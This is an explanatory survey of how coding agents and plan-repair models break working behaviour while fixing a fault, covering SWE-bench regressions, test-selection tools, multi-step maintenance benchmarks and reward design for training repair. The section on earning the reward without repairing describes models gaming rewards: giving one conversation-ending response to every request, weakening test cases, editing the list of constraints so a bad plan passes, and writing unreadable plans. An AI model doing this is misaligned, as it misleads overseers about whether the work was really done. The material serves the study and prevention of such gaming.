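Few studies of plans count what a repair breaks, but software engineers have done this for decades. Most software projects keep a collection of tests, small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the right answer. Developers can run the same tests before and after a change. If a test passed before and fails afterwards, the change broke something that worked, which is called a regression. Researchers have now used such tests on thousands of changes by coding agents.

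SWE-bench, the most popular benchmark for these agents, has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. In each task, the agent reads a description of a real problem and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. OpenAI hired 93 developers to remove flawed tasks, and the 500 that remain form SWE-bench Verified. Two groups of tests decide whether a patch succeeds:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail before the patch and have to pass after it. They check that the patch solves the problem.
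- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass before the patch and still have to pass after it. They check for regressions.

In the table move, the reviewer's demand for a comparison before the deletion works like a fail-to-pass test, and the company's four conditions work like pass-to-pass tests. Edit A meets the reviewer's demand but breaks the 45-minute limit, which is one of the company's conditions.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

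Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests. Cai, Liu and colleagues recount in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) that studies of automatic program repair had shown by 2015 that a plausible patch can still be wrong. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) was an early check for this problem in patches written by language models. It examined the patches that SWE-Agent, an early coding agent, had written with GPT-4. Of the patches that had counted as successes on SWE-bench Verified, 12.5% were incorrect and another 9.8% were incomplete. Excluding these, along with successes on tasks whose description gave the solution away, lowered the agent's score from 22.4% to 10.0%.

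Part of the problem was that SWE-bench ran only the test files that the developers had changed when they fixed the issue themselves. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) also ran the projects' other tests on patches by three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench had accepted failed at least one test that the developers' own patch passed.

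They then had a language model write new tests to find differences between the agents' patches and the developers'. It found differences in 29.6% of the accepted patches. A difference isn't always a mistake, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but broke something unrelated.

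One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When users turned off automatic evaluation, it also rejected ordinary points. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted ordinary points again, but also those with imaginary coordinates. The developers had instead corrected the check. The agent's patch resembles edit B, which prevents an unsafe deletion by removing the deletion.

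In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from something extra the agent's patch did, and in only 4 from something it left out. Some of the additions may be harmless, but a reviewer who only checks that a patch does everything required would miss the harmful ones.

Some patches also make only part of the necessary changes. Cai and colleagues inspected 812 patches by three models from 2025 and found 52 that did this. In one case, the developers had changed how a program handles missing values in two places, but the model changed only one of them.

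Even a test that runs may miss an error. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a function that fits a curve to data and must handle missing values. The original test removed values from both inputs at once. One agent's patch passed that test but failed when only one input had missing values. The researchers also found that SWE-bench's program for reading test results misread some that ran over two lines. With new tests and a corrected program, they found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as successes.

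### Telling an agent which tests are at risk

Running every test after every change can take too long in a large project, so engineers often run only the tests that depend on the changed code. These tests correspond to the footprint of a changed step in a plan.

Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, built a tool that makes this selection for coding agents. It reads a project's code and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests use which code. It then ranks the tests that a change could affect by

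score = 0.7 · w + 0.3 · c

where w depends on the kind of connection between the test and the changed code, and c on how reliable that connection is. A test that uses the changed code directly scores about 0.97. A test that reaches it through other functions scores 0.66, and one that only imports the changed file scores 0.49. The agent gets the result as a text file. After a change, it looks up the relevant tests, runs them and corrects any failures before it submits the patch.

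The main experiment tested Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model that the researchers compressed to run on a home computer, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It compared three sets of instructions. The first was a normal prompt. The second told the agent to work test-first, writing a test before the code that should pass it. The third added the list of tests at risk and short instructions for using it.

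| Result | Normal prompt | Test-first | Test-first with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tasks with no patch | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Pass-to-pass tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke something | 26 of 86 (30.2%) | 25 of 75 (33.3%) | 25 of 74 (33.8%) |
| Patches that broke every such test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

(Alonso and colleagues give the last percentage in the fourth row as 33.3%, which doesn't quite match their count of 25 out of 74.)

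The share of broken tests fell by 70% with the list, but the share of patches that broke something didn't fall. The two measures differ because a single patch can break hundreds of tests. With the normal prompt, 402 of the 562 broken tests came from two patches for separate tasks in the astronomy library Astropy. With the list, the agent broke 12 tests in one of these tasks and submitted no patch for the other.

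Alonso and colleagues give separate figures for five tasks with severe regressions. Without those five, the share of broken tests is 1.8% with the normal prompt, 1.6% with test-first instructions and 1.7% with the list. The differences in the full results therefore come almost entirely from these five tasks, and on four of them the agent with the list submitted no patch. The reduced figures are not a fair test of the tool, because they leave out the tasks on which it might have helped most.

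The experiment therefore suggests that a list of at-risk tests can prevent some very destructive patches, partly because the agent gives up more often. There is no evidence that patches broke something less often with the list. The result for test-first instructions is also uncertain. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions left less room for the code and encouraged larger changes, and they note that stronger models may not have this problem. They didn't test any of the differences for statistical significance.

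They also report that no patch both solved its problem and caused a regression. If so, all the regressions came from failed attempts. However, SWE-bench normally counts a problem as solved only if the patch passes both kinds of test, which would make this result true by definition. The researchers say they counted only the fail-to-pass tests, but their published figures don't show whether they did.

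### Regressions over many changes

Testing an agent on a single patch shows little about how well it would maintain the same software for months. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 stretches of development from 68 Python projects, averaging 233 days and 71 changes each. An agent starts from the old code and has up to 20 rounds to match the later version's behaviour. In each round, one copy of the model reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second copy changes the code.

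The researchers counted the runs in which no passing test ever broke. Of the 20 models they tested, most managed this in fewer than a quarter of their runs, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, managed it in more than half.

These are demanding standards, because an independent 3.4% risk of a regression in each of 20 rounds would spoil half of all runs. The prompts also forbid both copies of the model from running tests. The first copy learns which tests fail after each round, but the second can't check its changes before submitting them. An agent that can run the tests would probably cause fewer lasting regressions.

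In later rounds, regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11 of the 20. Both counts are close to half, so this is weak evidence of a general trend.

#### Agents that build on their own changes

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's earlier changes affect its later work. The researchers built 100 sequences of three real tasks from 50 Python projects. The agent did the second and third tasks twice, once on code where the developers had done the earlier tasks and once on code where the agent had. The later task and its tests were the same both times, so the difference in results shows the effect of the inherited code.

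The researchers first confirmed that the developers' own changes, applied in order, passed all the tests except a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. They then ran five coding systems, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 1,996 paired attempts. In the table below, an attempt counts as a success if the agent solves the new task and all tests from earlier tasks also pass.

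| State of the agent's own code at the start | Attempts | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All attempts | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Agents did as well starting from their own earlier work as from the developers' code, provided that work had passed its tests. If some earlier tests had failed, the agents almost never ended with everything working. This is partly because an inherited failure counts against an agent until the agent fixes it. But the agents also solved the new task less often, by 7.6 percentage points.

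In one project, the agent had to write a function that reads a list of changes from text. Its method for splitting the text into lines dropped the line endings, and the tests failed. In the next task, it reused the same method elsewhere in the code and failed again. When it started instead from the developers' correct version, it copied their method and succeeded.

Many of these inherited failures come from unfinished work rather than regressions. At the start of the second task, the only earlier tests are those for the first task, so any failure among them means the agent never completed that task. In 28% of cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. The results therefore probably show more about the effects of unfinished work than of breaking things. The agents also couldn't see the tests, so they had no direct way to find out what they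 had left unfinished.

Code style seems to have mattered less. Pan and colleagues looked at six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size and how many other parts of the program depended on them. None predicted when a change that passed its tests would hinder the next task, but there were only 36 such cases. Chen and colleagues found that all 20 of their models scored worse than the human developers on an index of code complexity. The two results are compatible, because three tasks may be too few for complicated code to cause trouble.

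A fix that passes the current tests can still cause failures later. In another project, the agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent corrected only the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. But later code relied on the names, and 8 of the 10 tests for the third task failed in the agent's version.

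### Results for stronger models

The strongest models in *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) preserved nearly all the behaviour that already worked but solved fewer than half of the tasks. The study tested eight agents on 119 tasks from scientific software. Each agent could use public tests while it worked, and hidden tests then determined whether it had succeeded.

| Agent's model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests passed | Tasks fully solved |
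|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.6% | 97.4% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65.8% | 96.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.0% | 96.3% | 40.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.6% | 94.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.3% | 95.2% | 14.3% |

The eight agents' pass-to-pass figures range from 94.9% to 97.5%. These are average shares of tests, so they don't show how many patches broke something. If half the patches each broke one test in 20, the average would still be 97.5%. A patch that changes nothing would score 100%, as does any task with no pass-to-pass tests. This may be why the weakest agent scores nearly as well as the strongest on this measure.

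Xu and colleagues also sorted the failed attempts by cause. Of the 639 failures they classified, 211, or about a third, were patches that look right locally but don't fit the rest of the system, for instance because they correct one module and leave it incompatible with another. For Claude Opus 5 the share was 21 of 58. So this is still a common way for strong models to fail, even though they rarely break a large share of the existing tests.

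### Twice the output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that heavy use of AI at a software company did not come with a rise in the share of code changes that were later reverted, restoring the old code, or in the rate of follow-up fixes. Reverts might be expected to rise if agents often damaged working code. The study covered 802 developers, whose head of technology had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average developer submitted 44.3 sets of changes per month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them.

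This large-scale evidence from real work suggests that the regressions seen in benchmarks don't have to reach a company's finished product. Developers can run tests, review the code and correct mistakes before they accept a change. The agent lacks some of these opportunities in the benchmarks from *SWE-CI* and from Pan and colleagues.

Reverts are a coarse measure, though, because they count only damage that someone noticed and chose to undo, and human review became less common. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Even at a flat revert rate, total reverts increase with the number of changes, which grew to 3.1 times its earlier level at the company.

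Developers also submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. The company was unusually favourable to AI tools, with no limits on their use, and the gains came mostly in projects started since 2022. In older code, the estimated gain was only 12% and not statistically significant. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how safely agents change old systems with many hidden dependencies.

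### Rechecking the complete program by proof

Tests cover only some inputs, but a formal verifier can prove that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification allows. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines such verifiers with repair. Its benchmark has 400 programming problems, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. A model reads a request in ordinary English, writes its own formal specification and then writes a program to meet it.

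If the proof fails, the repair method works as follows:

1. The model divides the verifier's complaints into separate problems and suggests a repair for each.
2. It writes several new versions of the program, which may address one problem, several together or try another approach.
3. The verifier checks each version as a complete program against the whole specification.
4. The method returns the first version that passes. If none does, the next round normally starts from the last version checked.

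The model can't change the specification during these repairs, so a version that solves one problem but violates another part of the specification fails the check. A round can still produce a version with more faults than the one before it, but the method never accepts a version that breaks a stated requirement.

Requirements missing from the specification have no such protection. On the C problems, repair raised the number of DeepSeek V3.2's programs that passed verification from 34 to 60, but the number that also had a specification covering the whole request rose only from 8 to 11. On average, the model's specifications covered 32% of the requirements the researchers had listed.

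Stronger models had less trouble, but still failed on many problems at this stage. With all the researchers' methods, Claude Sonnet 5 produced 361 verified programs out of 400, and 262 of them had a complete specification. When the researchers supplied the correct specification, it produced 391 verified programs.

Writing a fuller specification can make a program harder to verify. When Kimi-K2.7-Code wrote more thorough specifications for the Rust problems, specification coverage rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60. Qian and colleagues suggest that the proofs became harder, and that some specifications may also have been needlessly complicated or strict. A model can therefore have a high verification rate because its specifications are too weak.

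### How far the comparison with plans holds

Rerunning old checks after each edit works for plans as well as for software. When software developers fix a fault, they often add a test for it so that later changes can't bring it back unnoticed. Likewise, after the reviewer's complaint, "compare before deleting" should become a permanent check alongside the company's four conditions. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the checks while it repairs the plan, just as Qian and colleagues keep the specification fixed.

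Dependency maps save testing time in software. That saving matters little for a short plan, because a validator can check the whole plan almost instantly. An agent needs the map mainly to find a repair when a check fails.

The results on inherited failures suggest that an agent should deal with a known fault before it makes further edits. In a plan, as in software, later steps may copy a faulty method or rely on a result that an earlier step never produced.

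Most plans don't come with tests, which is their biggest difference from software. A software project may collect thousands of tests over the years, whereas an agent often writes a plan for a single job. The closest substitute is the plan's list of constraints. A company that moves tables regularly could add to its list after each mistake, but a traveller planning one holiday has no earlier runs to learn from.

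Software tests also run the actual program, while a validator uses only a model, and the model's durations may be wrong. The agent could rehearse the move on a small copy of the table to test whether the steps work, but it would have to estimate how long they take on the full table.

The software studies also provide little evidence about shared limits. Most tests check whether a piece of code gives the right result, so two changes that each slow a program slightly can both pass. A developer can write a test with a time limit, but none of these studies counts failures of such tests separately. Their regression rates therefore don't show how often an agent would make the mistake in edit A, where every step works but the total is wrong.

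A developer can usually restore the old code after a bad change, so He and colleagues could use reverts to measure damage. An agent that has already deleted the old table cannot undo its change this way.

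## Training and testing models to keep the whole plan consistent

If training rewards a model only for fixing the reported fault, the model may learn to make edit A every time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For plan repair, the program can run a validator on the edited plan, but the program's designers must decide how to turn the validator's results into a single score.

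### Scoring edits to the table move

The table move has five requirements, the reviewer's rule and the company's four conditions. The original plan, edit A and edit B each break one of them. Three simple rewards give these scores:

| Plan | Hazard rule only | Average of all five | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Edit A (comparison before deletion) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
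| Edit B (no deletion) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Empty plan | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Edit C (snapshot, comparison after writes resume) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only edit C gets full marks under all three. The hazard-only reward gives a model no incentive to find edit C, because the simpler edits A and B score just as well. The average gives edit A the same score as an empty plan, which breaks only the condition on the final state because it never deletes the table or makes the service read-only.

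Software researchers use rewards of both kinds. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), a coding agent earns 1 if its patch passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test, and 0 otherwise. *CROCODIL* (2026) uses a weighted average. The model earns 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for tests that passed before the edit, and up to 0.4 for tests of the new behaviour. An edit that adds all the new behaviour but breaks one old test in 20 scores

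0.2 + 0.4 · 0.95 + 0.4 = 0.98

so the model loses very little by causing a regression.

Some rewards also favour small edits. *BoostAPR* (2026), a method for program repair, gives partial credit for passing tests and subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the patch, up to a limit. If the reward for the table move is the average minus η for each unit of plan distance, the unchanged plan earns 0.8, edit A earns 0.8 − η and edit C earns 1 − 2η. When η is above 0.1, the unchanged plan earns the most, so the model is rewarded for leaving the hazard in place.

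For a numerical limit, the reward can also depend on the size of the violation, as in the budget penalty that Bui and colleagues used for travel plans. A plan with 46 read-only minutes then scores better than one with 51, so the model can learn to reduce a violation even before it can eliminate it.

### When full success is rare

An all-or-nothing reward measures the right thing, but a model may succeed too rarely to learn from it. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all attempts get the same score, the group teaches the model nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures is

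1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight independent attempts per group, a model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds 1% of the time has an 8% chance.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared four rewards on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips with budgets and other constraints. They first fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on 1,198 successful runs by a stronger model. The dense reward then combined the share of constraints met with bonuses for meeting all constraints of one type and for full success. The semi-sparse reward kept only the bonuses. The staged reward began as the dense one and ended as all-or-nothing. The table gives the share of trips that met every constraint:

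| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Then dense reward | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Then semi-sparse reward | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Then all-or-nothing reward | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Then staged reward | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards, while the largest does best with the dense one. But the all-or-nothing reward came within 3.3 points of the best result at every model size. With 1,000 test trips, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, even before allowing for variation between training runs.

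The fine-tuning probably mattered more than the choice of reward. Before it, the models met every constraint in at most 0.1% of trips, so an all-or-nothing reward would have given them almost no successes to learn from. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* when they used the validator VAL for the reward, and they had to start with a model already trained on correct plans.

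These models wrote plans from scratch. Successes may be less rare in repair, because the old plan already meets most of the requirements.

### Penalizing a repair for what it breaks

A reward can directly compare the repaired version with the original. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on programming-contest problems. The model receives a faulty program and one test that it fails, and writes a repaired version. The reward is 1 if the repaired version passes that test and every test that the original passed, and 0 otherwise. The model never sees the other tests.

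For the table move, this reward gives 0 to edits A and B and 1 to edit C, as the all-or-nothing reward does. The two rewards differ when a plan has a second fault. If the new server also had too little disk space, a repair that removed the hazard but left the disk problem alone would get 1 under Tang and colleagues' rule and 0 under all-or-nothing. The model can therefore succeed more often while learning, and it still gets no reward for damaging the plan.

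A later training stage deals with faults that the given tests miss. The same model, in a second role, reads the repaired program and writes a test intended to break it. The model then repairs the program again. Any regression still earns 0. Otherwise, the model earns 0.1 for each additional hidden test the program passes, up to a total of 1, plus another 1 if it passes them all.

After this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved an average of 34.7% of the problems in four benchmarks. An untrained copy that received feedback from failed tests solved 14.6%, and a copy trained only for the first repair stage solved 26.3%. Tang and colleagues didn't train a version without the regression rule or report how many repairs broke a passing test, so we can't tell from these results how much damage the rule prevented.

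Giving 0 for any regression also means that fixing five faults but breaking one requirement scores no better than changing nothing. A milder reward gives 1 for removing the hazard and subtracts λ for each requirement the edit breaks. Edit A then earns 1 − λ. With λ at 0.5, a model that rarely finds edit C would still learn to make edit A. With λ above 1, it would score higher by leaving the plan alone, which is reasonable only if the agent then reports the hazard and doesn't run the plan.

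### Ways to earn the reward without repairing the plan

A model can also learn to give a useless answer that scores well. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a travel-planning case in which the reward checked the hard constraints only after the plan had met all the easy ones. The model's score rose steadily during training, but it had learned to give the same response to every request, which met some easy constraints and ended the conversation. The researchers then changed the reward to check each hard constraint as soon as the plan met the matching easy one.

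Edit B and the empty plan are cheats of this kind under a hazard-only reward. Another cheat is to change the requirements. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists weakening the test cases among the tricks its reward has to prevent. An agent that could edit the company's list of conditions could raise the 45-minute limit to 51 and submit edit A.

A mistake in the scoring can lead a model to write nonsense. Belcamino and colleagues gave 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a plan that ran but missed the goal, 0 for a plan that VAL couldn't read, and −0.1 for a plan with an unmet precondition. A model that can't satisfy the preconditions therefore scores better by writing an unreadable plan.

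Refusal needs its own score, because sometimes no valid repair exists. If every refusal earned r, a model would do best to refuse whenever its chance of a successful repair was below r. It would then give up on hard cases that have a solution. Training can avoid this by rewarding a refusal only if a solver has proved that there is no valid repair.

Penalizing a model for leaving things alone can reward it for making them worse. *Turbo Harness* (2026) trains a model to adapt the software around an agent to each task. On several benchmarks, a model that answers that no change is needed earns the unmodified software's score minus 0.05, but never less than 0. Suppose the unmodified software succeeds 80% of the time, with each success worth 1 and each failure worth 0. Leaving it alone earns 0.8 · 0.95 = 0.76 on average, so the model would earn more by making a change that lowers the success rate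 to 77%.

### Learning to refill a damaged region

*Plan-and-Patch* trains one model both to write whole plans and to repair them. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, whereas most language models write from left to right. This lets it take into account the steps on both sides of a gap. During a repair, the model changes only the marked region.

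The researchers collected repair examples in two ways. They ran early versions of the planner, kept the plans that failed, and had Claude Sonnet 5 compare each one with a working plan and mark the smallest set of steps that explained the failure. They also deliberately damaged working plans, for instance by changing an object or a prerequisite. In both cases, the model learned to write the working plan's text for the marked region. This produced 1,462 examples for household tasks and 1,928 for tasks in which an agent crafts items from ingredients. Training the model to repair plans after it had learned to write them hardly changed repair performance and made it much worse at writing whole plans, so the final version learned both together.

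When a judge that could see a working plan marked the region to repair, the diffusion model repaired 28.4% of the failed household plans and 15.5% of the failed crafting plans. A left-to-right model with the same training repaired 27.7% and 18.3%, respectively. Much of the difficulty in the household tasks was finding the region. On the 126 failures suitable for this comparison, the diffusion model's success rate fell from 31.7% to 14.3% when the executor had to choose the region from the record of the run.

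The two kinds of model differed more on Natural Plan, a benchmark of trips and meetings for which neither had special training. The researchers blanked out parts of correct plans, and a validator checked each completed plan as a whole:

| Repair cases | Diffusion model | Left-to-right model |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,661 | 53.7% | 27.0% |
| Trips | 93.3% | 35.7% |
| Meetings | 18.1% | 19.2% |
| Two blanks that depend on each other | 34.2% | 0.7% |

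These results suggest that a diffusion model is better at coordinating changes in two places, at least for trips. They don't measure the effect of the repair training, because neither model had received it.

Keeping text fixed also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the plan still works. If the marked region in the table move contained only step 4, the model couldn't produce edit C, which takes a snapshot earlier and deletes the old table after step 5. It could still find a valid plan, but it would have to allow writes inside the region, and the fixed step 5 would then allow them again. A model that had learned only to replace a faulty step with a correct one would be more likely to write edit A. *Plan-and-Patch* leaves consistency between local edits and the goals of the whole task to future work.

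### Learning from a validator's corrections

In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) add corrections to the prompt instead of changing the model. The model writes its plan as a series of small function calls, such as one that lists the permitted moves from a position. When a plan fails, a program finds the first invalid action, works out the right answer for the corresponding call and adds it to the prompt as an example. After 60 practice problems, the prompt stays the same and the model gets no further feedback.

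On a small grid with two rooms, DeepSeek V3, a model from 2024, obeyed the walls in 89% of its plans when given the corrections and in 40% without them. The best other method reached 59%. About 2,000 characters of corrections worked better than 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems.

Some plans obeyed every rule but didn't reach the goal. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, 46% of plans were valid but only 20% succeeded. Pushing the box into a corner is a legal move that can make the puzzle unsolvable. Kumar and Cohen suspect that avoiding such traps requires looking several moves ahead, which corrections to single steps can't fully teach. In the table move, the correction "compare before deleting" would lead to edit A as easily as to edit C. An example could teach the time limit if it included the running total, such as by showing that a comparison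 can't begin once the service has been read-only for 33 minutes.

In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues at MIT (2025) trained a model in two phases to reason through each step of a plan. First, the model trains on correct and deliberately faulty plans, with explanations. Some faulty plans have unmet preconditions, some miss the goal, and some include a fact that changes without an action changing it. Second, the model writes out the state before and after every action, VAL checks each transition, and the model trains on the results. One round of updates improves the reasoning steps and another improves the final plan.

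The researchers compared feedback that only marked an action as valid or invalid with feedback that explained the error. Llama-3-8B had these results on 100 problems of each kind:

| Problems | Untrained | First phase only | Both phases, valid or invalid | Both phases, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 28% | 78% | 89% | 94% |
| Blocks with disguised names | 1% | 32% | 49% | 64% |
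| Deliveries | 11% | 23% | 72% | 79% |

Explanations helped in all 12 comparisons, including those with GPT-4 and with fewer rounds. But the problems had no durations, action costs or time constraints, so this training didn't cover the kind of mistake in edit A. The models also wrote new plans rather than editing existing ones.

A model can instead learn which repair tool to use. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose among 21 tools. Some correct the formal description of the problem, and others reorder a plan's actions or fill gaps. The researchers first had GPT-5-mini choose tools on training problems and kept only the runs that ended with a valid plan. The small model learned to imitate the choices in those runs, except for three simple choices that fixed rules handle. It solved 94.9% of the problems in PlanBench, a collection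 of standard planning tasks, compared with 91.6% for GPT-5-mini. Its choices cost $0.004 per problem instead of about $0.18.

Mangannavar and colleagues treat every choice in a successful run as correct, but a run can succeed because a later repair undid the damage from an earlier one. If an agent made edit A and later changed it to edit C, both changes would count as good choices in the training data. The researchers had a language model remove runs with incoherent steps, which may catch some of these cases.

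The measure of success has a similar weakness. The tools can rewrite the formal problem as well as the plan, and VAL checks the final plan against the final version of the problem. A repair that dropped a condition from the goal could therefore count as a success.

### A test that counts the damage

None of these training studies reports how often a repair breaks a requirement outside the part it edits. *Plan-and-Patch* comes closest. Its Natural Plan validator would reject such a repair, but the results don't separate these failures from badly filled gaps. The paper also measures how often a repaired plan keeps the text of every completed step. The diffusion model kept it in 40% of household repairs and 55% of crafting repairs, but this doesn't show whether the plans still met their requirements.

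To count the damage, researchers could start with plans that meet every requirement and introduce one hazard into each. They might replace a tool with an unsafe one or add a safety rule, as the reviewer did in the table move. A validator would confirm that exactly one requirement now fails. Each plan would then appear in three versions that differ only in their limits:

| Version | Read-only limit | Whole-job limit | Edit A | Edit C | Right response |
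|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 55 min | 60 min | valid | valid | Repair the plan |
| Collision | 45 min | 60 min | too long read-only | valid | Repair the plan |
| No valid repair | 45 min | 50 min | breaks both limits | job too long | Report the conflict |

In the last version, the original five steps and the comparison take 52 minutes in total, so no ordering can meet the 50-minute limit. A solver should check whether each plan has a valid repair.

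The collision and no-collision versions have the same steps, hazard and wording, so if a model breaks more constraints in the collision version, a longer plan or a harder hazard can't be the reason. The prompt should include every constraint, so that the model isn't tested on one it wasn't given. Researchers who train a model for this task should also keep some domains and types of constraint out of the training data, for instance by training on time limits and testing on disk space.

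The test needs several measures, because very simple strategies can do well on any one of them. With equal numbers of the three versions, and plans in which the unsafe step is necessary for the goal, these strategies would score as follows:

| Strategy | Hazards removed | Cases with a newly broken constraint | Right responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always insert the obvious fix | 100% | 67% | 33% |
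| Always delete the unsafe step | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always return the plan unchanged | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always refuse | 0% | 0% | 33% |

Running such strategies also exposes bad test cases. *Plan-and-Patch* tried removing the blanks from its first 5,000 Natural Plan cases, and the validator accepted 46.3% of the results. It then kept only cases in which the original text passed and a nonsense filling failed. Removing the blanks succeeded in 1.3% of the remaining 2,661 cases.

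A report on the test should give four results for each version:

1. **Hazards removed:** the share of cases in which the new plan no longer has the reported fault.
2. **Constraints newly broken:** the share of cases in which the new plan violates something the old plan satisfied, and the total number of such violations.
3. **Preservation:** the share of cases in which the model makes a valid repair and keeps every commitment that others rely on, such as the time promised to customers for saving changes again.
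4. **Refusals:** the share of cases in which the model reports that no valid repair exists. This is right in the last version and wrong in the other two.

Every system's percentage should be calculated over all the cases in that version, including those for which it returned nothing. Percentages of submitted patches, as in the TDAD experiment on code repair, cover a different set of tasks for each system, and a system can improve its percentage by submitting nothing for the hard ones.

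### How many cases the test needs

A system that breaks nothing in 300 trials may still damage about 1% of plans. If the true rate of damage is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no damage in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model breaks a constraint in 1% of trials, the chance of seeing no broken constraints in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, after n trials without a broken constraint, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. These should all be collision cases, because a model that always makes edit A would pass any number of cases without a collision.

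Comparing systems also takes many cases. If one system damages 15 of 300 plans, its true damage rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. Researchers need about 900 cases per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction from 5% to 2.5%. They may need fewer if they test both systems on the same plans and compare the results case by case.

Cases made from the same plan are not independent. Suppose the 300 trials come from 100 plans with three hazards each, and the results for one plan have a correlation of 0.5. The trials then carry about as much information as

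300 / (1 + 2 · 0.5) = 150

independent ones, so the upper limit after no damage is 2%, not 1%. The *Plan-and-Patch* researchers allowed for this in their analysis of Natural Plan. Their 2,661 cases came from 696 tasks, so they repeatedly drew whole tasks at random, with all their cases, and recalculated the difference between the models. The resulting 95% interval ran from 23.8 to 29.6 percentage points.

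### Whether training can replace the check

Unlike a validator, training can cover requirements that nobody has written in a formal language. A model could learn from examples that travellers dislike exhausting days or that companies like to keep a fallback. Many agents also use tools that have no formal model. Even where a validator is available, a better-trained model needs fewer rounds of repair. Verma and colleagues expect their training to reduce the number of these rounds, but they still recommend outside verification when safety matters.

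What a model learns may not transfer to new kinds of plans. Belcamino and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 examples from ten planning domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains but for none of 500 problems in two other domains. In the two other domains, its plans mostly satisfied the preconditions but looped without reaching the goal. Training with VAL's validation results as the reward led to valid plans for 78.1% of problems in the familiar domains and again for none in the others.

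A larger model with more varied training would probably do better. Mangannavar and colleagues withheld four domains from training, and their 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on those domains stayed within about 8 points of its usual level. But the model only had to choose repair tools, and a validator still checked every plan.

A test also gives only an average rate of damage for plans like those in the test. A company that makes 1,000 repairs a year with a model that damages 1% of plans should expect about ten damaged plans, and the test can't show which ones. A validator checks the plan that the agent is about to run, and can usually find violations of stated limits in a fraction of a second. Dropping this check would save very little, so training would have to be almost perfect to justify it.

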